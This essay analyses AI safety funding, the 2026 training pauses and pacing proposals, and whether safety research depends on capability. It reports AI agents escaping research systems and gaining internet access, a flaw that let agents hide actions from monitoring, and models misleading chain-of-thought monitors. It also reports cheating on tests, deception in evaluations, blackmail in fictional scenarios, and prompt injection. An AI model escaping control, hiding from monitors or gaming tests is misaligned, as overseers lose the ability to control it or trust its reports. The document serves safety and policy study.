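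The number of people working on AI safety is also hard to estimate. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other safety work, such as policy. He counted staff at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so he missed researchers elsewhere who study the same problems. Headcounts also leave out the growing part of the work done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

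### Public and philanthropic grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and supported about 60 projects in eight countries. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million within five months.

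Adding up such announcements can count the same money twice. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both support the Alignment Project, a public programme, so their contributions may be counted as both public and company spending.

The £27 million in grants would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's safety compute, on the rough estimate above. But the grants mostly pay for people, and they can support work on problems that companies have little commercial reason to study. The number of projects doesn't measure how much earlier any technique will arrive. The institute could get better evidence by following applicants who narrowly missed funding, as economists did with medical grants.

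### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured for work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's compute had never come close to 20 per cent.

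OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise through other teams. Outsiders could check whether it has done so only if the company published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how it classifies its research.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of whatever OpenAI later acquired. If a company sets aside 20 per cent of its present capacity for safety and its total capacity then doubles every year, safety's share falls to 10 per cent after one year and 1.25 per cent after four.

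*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share covers salaries as well as compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 per cent, but it is clearly much higher.

By a rough estimate from Gan's equations, safety researchers would learn about 1.7 times as fast if a lab raised safety from 6 to 33 per cent of its research compute. Taking that compute from capability research would slow capability progress by about 16 per cent. Together, these changes would roughly double the safety knowledge gained for each step in capability. This doubling depends on Gan's assumption that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

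In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls and independent audits. Gan notes that the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

### What stopped in 2026

Developers have also paused some work on capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the most dangerous level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

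Help Net Security describes the first pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the end date of the company's largest run, and Anthropic described its restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the change to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

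| When | Developer | What stopped | For how long | Safety work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation of research systems, simulated attacks, wider monitoring |
| Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to test safeguards and model behaviour |
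| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks | Alignment and security improvements |
| About 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attempts by AI agents to escape, repairs, a ban on internet access |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | Unknown |

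The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September.) GPT-6.1 Astra had a related problem in internal tests, where it did not reliably stay within what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

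In both August and September, OpenAI worked mostly on security and monitoring. This work makes it harder for a model to escape or do harm unnoticed, but it doesn't change what the model would try to do. In August, OpenAI also used smaller training runs to gather evidence about alignment.

The August restrictions also interrupted some safety research. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters on any task that let them execute code or reach the internet, and many tasks stayed on hold until engineers upgraded the systems. The company prioritised moving safety and alignment work to the new systems. At the productivity Gan assumes, 11 days of normal safety research would remove about 3 per cent of all later danger. A pause that also stopped safety researchers would achieve less, unless the security repairs made up the difference.

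AI developers did not all pause at the same time. Anthropic restricted some of its training in August, but it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's second pause. A release mostly reflects earlier work, so this alone doesn't show that Anthropic was training new models that week.

Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research itself.

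METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This matters for pacing because limiting training compute would not directly address progress that comes from better research.

An acceleration of this size could easily hide the effect of a short pause. A company that doubled its speed and stopped for 11 days would still make more than 23 months of progress in a year, measured at its old speed. In Gan's equations, the doubling would also be enough to cancel the gain from raising safety to a third of research compute, unless AI accelerated safety research as well.

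### Calls to slow everyone down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later included the change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

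Promises have been a poor guide to what AI developers do. In the team's first year, OpenAI apparently provided far less compute than it had pledged, while Anthropic restricted its training six months after dropping its promise to pause.

By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause development so that alignment research could keep up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. On 28 July, 1,134 people who worked at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) puts the later total at 1,324. The signatories wanted a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and, according to Fudenberg and Koh, asked the US government to support an international effort to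 develop the tools for doing so. Signing the letter did not commit their employers to slow down.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly and spend the extra time on safety research. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. But Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, thought companies would pace themselves safely, whereas Amodei also wanted government regulation. President Donald Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

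Anthropic committed to one part of Amodei's plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's accounts to mean that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The accounts also include a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve AI. METR's findings do not show whether Amodei's essay had any effect, because METR's data ended only about six weeks after he published it.

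METR's visit was separate from the promised evaluators' work, but it exposed a difficulty they will also face. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to the findings in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the company had removed details of what was driving the acceleration, partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because they could show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Rivals need to see each other's progress to trust an agreement, but publishing how they made it could speed everyone up.

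### Who benefits from pacing

Some critics suspect the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation before the recent calls, saying in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to capture its regulators. Albergotti (2025) reported the attack in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

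A rule can protect incumbents even if its supporters are sincere. If every company must slow down together, the leader keeps its lead, whereas a leader that slows down alone gives up some of it. The critics' objection therefore applies much more to a common rule than to a voluntary pause, although, judging by the models, a common rule would also delay dangerous capabilities most.

MINT Research reports that Brad Carson, in a debate about pacing, took the term to mean requiring developers to get permission for training runs above a compute threshold. He cited American regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration as precedents. A high threshold would leave small developers free to work on weaker systems, but a challenger that wanted to overtake the leaders would need permission too. If the process were slow or expensive, an established company could bear the delay or expense more easily.

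A pacing rule could make AI safer even if it also made the leading companies richer. A government that wanted only the safety benefit would have to look for ways to limit the companies' advantage, such as auctioning permits or taxing the profits.

### How much time one developer can add

If the leading developer stops alone, it delays the next level of capability only until a rival reaches it. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. If the rival carries on as before, that next level arrives two months late instead of six.

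Open models, which anyone can download and run, give another idea of how long such a delay might last. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged the best closed ones by four months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the leading developer withheld a new system, an open model of similar ability might therefore appear about four months after the planned release, and a closed rival could appear sooner. Developers can't recall copies of an open model after releasing it.

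At the safety productivity Gan assumes, four months of research would remove about 29 per cent of all later danger. This gain is available only once, because stopping for another four months would not delay the frontier again if rivals had already moved ahead.

The four-month lag isn't a firm limit. Companies may have private systems that are more capable than their released ones, which would make the real gap larger. Developers of open models may also learn from the outputs of closed ones, so they could progress more slowly if the leaders released nothing. The lag in a particular dangerous skill may differ from the lag in general ability.

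### Whether any date moved

The clearest example of a changed date is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October and then shelved. The company still had the model, and withholding a release gives little protection against a model that escapes during training or internal use, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

OpenAI also said that its tighter security had significantly delayed its most advanced research. This is good evidence that some capability work happened later than planned. But it doesn't show how much later a dangerous capability will arrive, because OpenAI may make up the time with more compute or better methods, and rivals may reach the capability first.

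During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October. Had it kept training during the search, its models would have run for longer in systems they could escape. The pause therefore shortened a dangerous delay, but the repairs still came after models had escaped.

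The repairs may also be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had earlier reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several flaws. Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October.

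One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their source code in February without realising that it was a security risk, but they did not release a new version at the time. Anyone using the released version remained exposed for months. Releasing the fix would have been the fastest way to protect these users sooner.

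## Whether AI safety has a single, independent backstop

OpenAI's September repairs closed particular holes in particular systems, and somebody will probably have to look for new ones when the next model arrives. Treating AI safety as a search for a backstop, like the one in the oil models, combines three claims:

- A single solution would remove most of the danger.
- The date of that solution does not depend on how fast capability advances.
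- The solution keeps working as AI systems become more capable.

Any one of these could be false while the others are true. For example, a solution might last indefinitely but be impossible to find until researchers have very capable systems to test it on.

### One solution or many layers

Developers currently rely on many safeguards at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), none of them reliably prevents harmful behaviour in every context, so a developer may need to train a model to be safe, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filters prevent a lot of accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra compute and some attacks get past them.

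Suppose three layers of defense each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But attackers can search for wording that fools every layer, so more will get through in practice.

Even a model with good motives would need some of these layers, because people can deceive it about what they want. In the report's example, someone asks how to reach a car's ignition switch in one conversation and which wires to connect in another. Each question is innocent enough, but together the answers explain how to steal the car.

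Tests of current models also suggest that safety is not one property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, or standardised tests. If a single underlying quality made models safe, one factor should explain most of the differences between them. One factor explains 47 per cent, while three explain 77 per cent. One of the three is strictness. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Strictness was almost unrelated to the factor that included a test of truthfulness.

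A future technique could still improve all of these properties together. If none does, risk will fall gradually as people do more work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research seems to expect this. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, and he calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

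### Aligning one system that can do the rest

The best argument for a single backstop is that people might only need to align one AI system that is good enough at safety research, which could then solve the remaining problems. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do this. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike said he expected AI to take over one kind of research task after another while people concentrated on the rest.

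He wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks. If AI does 99 per cent of the work almost instantly, researchers can spend all their time on the remaining 1 per cent and get through a hundred times as much. If they have to do a fifth of the work themselves, they can go only five times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest.

The first such system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, and it could work without access to the open internet. Its supporters also expect people to find it easier to recognise a good idea than to think of one. Leike has since become more optimistic. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", though Transformer quotes him as saying that people still have to do the work.

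In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) dispute the idea that people can reliably check the results. They argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Under the plan, each generation of AI helps researchers estimate whether the next is safe to deploy. Researchers cannot test safety directly, because that would mean giving a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.

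Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on such questions. If people reward AI systems for research that looks convincing, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are worst at noticing. AI systems that share training data may also make the same mistakes. If fifty experiments all assume that a model can't tell when it is being tested, they provide much less evidence than fifty independent experiments would.

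Science has often recovered from bad judgement. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, however, a mistaken belief that a system is safe could lead developers to deploy it, and a catastrophe might happen before anyone corrects the mistake.

The plan also relies on a series of assessments. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, ten assessments will all be right only 60 per cent of the time. So aligning the first research system would be a backstop only if later assessments were extremely reliable, or if people could catch and correct mistakes before deployment.

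### What automated safety researchers can do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of this plan on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models the study used.

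An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method and apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program would then measure how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and they did not let agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

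The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents could optimise for only one benchmark, the results did not carry over.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

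The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each attempt, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it was partly luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas with more time and resources.

In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. This is encouraging for a plan in which each generation helps align the next, but the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent also optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so we don't know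 how well the agent would have done on other failures.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor in the main experiments, so the two could have shared the blind spots that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

The study suggests that the timing of safety discoveries depends at least partly on AI capabilities, because the agents could do this research only once AI had become good enough at it. According to Gan, Amodei has also argued that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years earlier. But the agents had benchmarks to optimise for every problem they worked on, and they would have none for a failure that nobody has identified.

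### Which research AI takes over first

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on AI strategy, has argued that how much safety work people must do depends on whether AI automates safety research or capability research first.

Suppose developers working without AI would reach a dangerous capability in three years. Preparing for it takes 100 person-years of safety research. Automation makes either kind of research ten times as fast.

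| When automation begins | When the danger arrives | Safety researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety after 1 year, capability after 2 | 2.1 years | 9 |
| Both after 1 year | 1.2 years | 34 |
| Both after 2 years | 2.1 years | 34 |
| Capability after 1 year, safety after 2 | 1.2 years | 84 |

If both kinds of research speed up together, the number of people needed is the same whether that happens after one year or two. If safety research speeds up first, nine people can do the work because they have more than a year of help from AI before the danger arrives. If capability research speeds up first, the danger arrives before safety researchers get any help from AI, and they need more than nine times as many people.

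Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect capability research to come first. Developers can train a model, measure its performance and try again, while safety researchers often have no direct measure of what they care about. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make progress on them slower than progress on capability.

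The gap might also be small. Much of the daily work in both safety and capabilities research is writing code and running experiments, so an AI that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. In Anthropic's sample week, safety's share of the research done by AI systems was about twice its share of research overall, which is weak evidence that automation of safety research isn't lagging at Anthropic.

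A funder could try to change the order by paying for better measures of safety, which would give AI agents more problems they can work on. But Bowkis and colleagues would warn that agents can improve a model's score on these measures without making the model safer.

### Safety research that needs or improves capability

Some safety research can't start until models are capable enough. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that in 2025 Anthropic began using this approach to study situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can't learn much about this from a small model that never recognises a test.

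Safety research can also improve capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kinds of answers they prefer more often. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, developed an influential version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with the same method and became a huge commercial success.

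Training with human feedback, a technique developed partly for safety, made AI much more useful and probably drew more money into capability research. But developers also adopted it without a regulator making them, because customers liked the result. A safety technique that only adds to costs would do less to speed up capability, but developers might not use it.

People can tell whether they like an answer more easily than whether it is true or good for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training models on human approval can therefore produce sycophancy or answers whose errors are hard to detect. Human feedback remains the main method for making models helpful and harmless, but other safeguards are still needed.

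### Whether safety scores just measure capability

If models became safer simply by becoming more capable, safety would not have to be discovered separately. Some benchmark results seem to support this idea. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They found that scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability scores than to scores on other tests of the same safety concept.

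In one widely used bias test, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning raises the score even if the bias remains. Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to agree more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

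More capable models did not always get better safety scores. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship between capability and safety scores was strongly negative. Tests of refusal and excessive refusal measured something distinct from capability, and models that did well on the refusal tests tended to do badly on the excessive refusal tests.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that how closely AI agents' safety scores track capability can depend on the scoring rule. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. More knowledgeable models had better overall accuracy (a correlation of 0.71), but they were hardly better at recognising the safe records (0.16). A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's official score.

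Wang and colleagues also gave each agent a safety score that depends on how much of a harmful task it completed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got the best score of the 18 models they compared on several benchmarks. An agent can look safe on this measure by refusing the task or by being unable to complete it, but only a model that refuses is likely to stay safe when it becomes more capable.

In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found reports from several other benchmarks that more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, but it did not verify these reports.

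A funder should check how a safety measure changes with capability before paying to improve it. If the score rises with capability anyway, some of the improvement would have happened without the grant. If it falls, safety research has to keep improving just to stop the risk from growing. Comparing existing models can't show which is happening, because developers also give their more capable models different safety training.

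### How long a safeguard lasts

Some safeguards have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high.

A safeguard that is good enough against an occasional attacker may also fail against a persistent one. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and further attempts are equally likely to work, the chance rises to about 97 per cent over fifty attempts.

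Other safeguards have become less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this useful but warns that models trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' chains of thought had become harder to monitor.

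New training methods can also bring back a problem that seemed to be under control. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that among early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so those fixes might not last either.

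Suppose researchers produce two new safeguards a year and each has a 25 per cent chance of becoming obsolete in any given year. In the long run, about eight will be working at any one time. If faster capability progress doubles that chance, the number falls to about four, even though researchers are as productive as before. Slowing capability would help in this case, but it would help much less if safeguards failed because attackers kept finding new tricks, which they can do even when the models stay the same.

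### Why the cause of discoveries matters for pacing

Gan's equations allow safety research to become more productive as capability rises, but his main scenario assumes that the same research effort produces the same amount of knowledge each month regardless of capability. The right time to slow down depends heavily on this assumption.

Let capability rise steadily from 0 to a dangerous level of 1, at a pace of v a year, so that the danger arrives after 1/v years. Suppose safety discoveries arrive at a yearly rate of

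0.2 + 0.4 × capability

Capability averages one half over the whole period, so the average rate is 0.4 a year and researchers can expect 0.4/v discoveries before the danger arrives. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.4/v)

Halving v from 0.5 to 0.25 delays the danger's arrival from two years to four and raises the chance from 55 to 80 per cent.

Suppose instead that researchers learn only from the new behaviour they see each time a model improves. If discoveries arrive at 0.8 per unit of capability, researchers can expect 0.8 of them by the time capability reaches 1, and have a 55 per cent chance of at least one, however long that takes. The table compares the two cases, using a rate of 0.4 discoveries a year for the independent one. In the last two columns, capability rises at v = 0.5 except during a one-year pause, when safety research continues.

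| Rate of safety discoveries | v = 0.5 | v = 0.25 | Pause at the start | Pause just before the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 a year at every capability level | 55% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 + 0.4 × capability a year | 55% | 80% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.8 per unit of capability gained | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

When the yearly rate of discovery rises with capability, a late pause is better because researchers spend the extra year with the best systems. Bostrom proposes a short pause after AGI for this reason. But nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so a developer who waits until the last moment may pause too late. Pausing at a capability of 0.8 would give a 73 per cent chance of a discovery, so leaving a safety margin lowers the chance by only about two percentage points in this example.

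If discoveries come only from advances in capability, slowing down gives researchers more time but nothing new to learn from, though developers could still use the time to adopt existing techniques. To make a discovery more likely, developers would need to learn more from each advance, for example by letting more outside researchers study a new model. Raising the rate of discovery from 0.8 to 1.2 per unit of capability would increase the chance of a discovery from 55 to 70 per cent, however fast capabilities advance.

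Discoveries could also come from both sources. If half of the expected discoveries at v = 0.5 come from time spent at each capability level and half from advances, halving the pace raises the chance from 55 to 70 per cent. Slowing down would still help, but less than if every discovery depended on time.

### Data that could separate these cases

If capability has always advanced at the same pace, past experience can't distinguish these cases, since all three rows of the table give a 55 per cent chance at v = 0.5. To tell them apart, researchers need to see what happens when the pace changes, or when people keep studying a model that stays the same.

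Open models offer one way to test whether safety findings depend more on new capability or on time, because anyone can study an old version for years. If useful safety findings about a model mostly come soon after its release, new capability is probably the main source. If they keep coming at a steady rate, time matters more. But researchers tend to move on to newer models, so the comparison would have to count findings per hour of work. Otherwise, a loss of interest would look like a lack of things left to discover.

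Researchers could also try new techniques on old models. If a 2026 method works well on a 2023 model, people didn't need a more capable model to test it on, though they may have needed better AI tools to think of it. To measure the effect of those tools, researchers could run an experiment like Chen and colleagues', giving agents based on older and newer models the same safety problems and the same compute.

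Pauses would provide more direct evidence, but the 2026 pauses were too short to reveal much about major discoveries. Even at a rate of 0.6 discoveries a year, the highest in the example, the chance of a discovery in 11 days is less than 2 per cent.

A longer pause could help show whether safety progress depends on time or on new capability, if developers counted smaller results. Suppose a company's safety researchers normally produce ten useful results a month, and the company stops improving its models for three months but keeps those researchers on the same work with the same access to the models. They should produce about 30 results if their progress depends on time, and far fewer if it depends on new capability. The company would have to define a useful result before the pause, since it would be easy afterwards to choose a definition that favoured either answer.

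## Forecasts and expert judgement

Until somebody measures how fast safety research progresses, funders have to rely partly on what people expect. One source is Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts of future events.

### Whether safety will come first

In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, users estimate the chance that someone will solve the control problem before anyone creates "weak" AGI. In December 2024 the median estimate from 212 forecasters was 1 per cent and the mean was 4.5 per cent, so some of them thought success much more likely.

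According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, a solution can be a way to align AI or another way to control it, such as limiting what it can do. AGI means a single system that meets four criteria, including passing for a human in a text conversation. The answer is No if the solution arrives after AGI, even if it arrives before superintelligence.

The forecast fell from 10 per cent in April 2022 to 1 per cent. This may be because forecasters came to expect AGI sooner, not because safety research had gone badly. In 2022 they gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2037, about 15 years away. If the yearly chance of a complete solution is constant, a 10 per cent chance over 15 years becomes a 2 per cent chance over three. On 26 October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first weakly general AI was September 2027.

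A solution to the control problem that comes after weak AGI might still be in time, because the median forecast in October 2026 was that superintelligence would follow weak AGI by about 28 months. Forecasters also gave only a 1 per cent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, so they don't seem to think survival depends on solving the control problem first. But the extinction figure deserves less trust than most, since forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

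In a narrower question on the site, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, NMorrison (2023) asked whether OpenAI would claim by 30 June 2027 to have solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The question opened in the month OpenAI set up its Superalignment team. In September 2025, 215 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent. Another company could solve the problem without changing the answer, and OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work.

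The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 11 per cent in November 2025, from 44 people. Philosophical competence is different from alignment, because an AI system could reason well about ethics and still pursue other goals. The question is part of the series *Five Years After AGI* (Metaculus, 2024), which generally assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction, so the forecast leaves out the worst failures of safety.

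### Counting partial techniques

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent and researchers find three techniques that each halve it. The risk falls to 5 per cent, but the control problem remains unsolved, and a forecaster could have put the chance of solving it at 1 per cent throughout. Some developers expect this kind of incremental progress. Transformer quotes Leike as saying that they can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models".

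A better question for this purpose is Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), where users forecast the share who will consider the techniques of the day sufficient. The median forecast rose from 24 per cent in January 2025 to 31 per cent in July and 41 per cent in September. The question can register gradual progress, but only 35 people had answered by September. Just two of them had joined since July, so the ten-point rise after July may have come from a few users changing their minds. The middle half of the September forecast ran from 22 to 55 per cent. Each expert will also decide what counts as sufficient.

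Asking how much a particular technique will reduce a particular risk would be more useful, but somebody would have to judge the answer. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council" for questions like this and notes that fewer of its questions would suit Metaculus, which asks for explicit and rigorous terms. A council would find it much harder to judge whether a monitor had halved the chance of a catastrophe that never happened than whether it had caught more attacks.

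### Why forecasts say little about funding

The 2022 essay mentions forecasts of how many safety papers researchers would publish and how much Open Philanthropy would spend, but says that few Metaculus questions covered the effects of particular interventions. To estimate the effect of funding, a funder needs to forecast what will happen with and without it, but can later check only the forecast for the option it chose.

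Even good conditional forecasts could mislead. Suppose forecasters give a safety technique a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if safety spending doubles and a 15 per cent chance if it doesn't. They may expect funders to double their spending only if the problem turns out to be unusually hard. The extra money could then appear to do harm even if it would help in every case.

A funder could avoid this by choosing at random between equally promising applicants and asking forecasters, before the draw, what each would achieve with and without a grant. The results would show whether the forecasters could judge the effect of money on small projects.

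### Surveys of researchers

Surveys have also asked experts outside forecasting sites about safety, but rarely for the dates a funder needs. *A Survey of AI Experts* (Field, 2025) asked 111 experts how familiar they were with safety concepts, what objections they had and how they reacted to arguments for safety. Their answers can help explain why some researchers don't work on safety, but can't be used to estimate when the problem will be solved. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describe a survey about governance in 2035 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Almost all the experts thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

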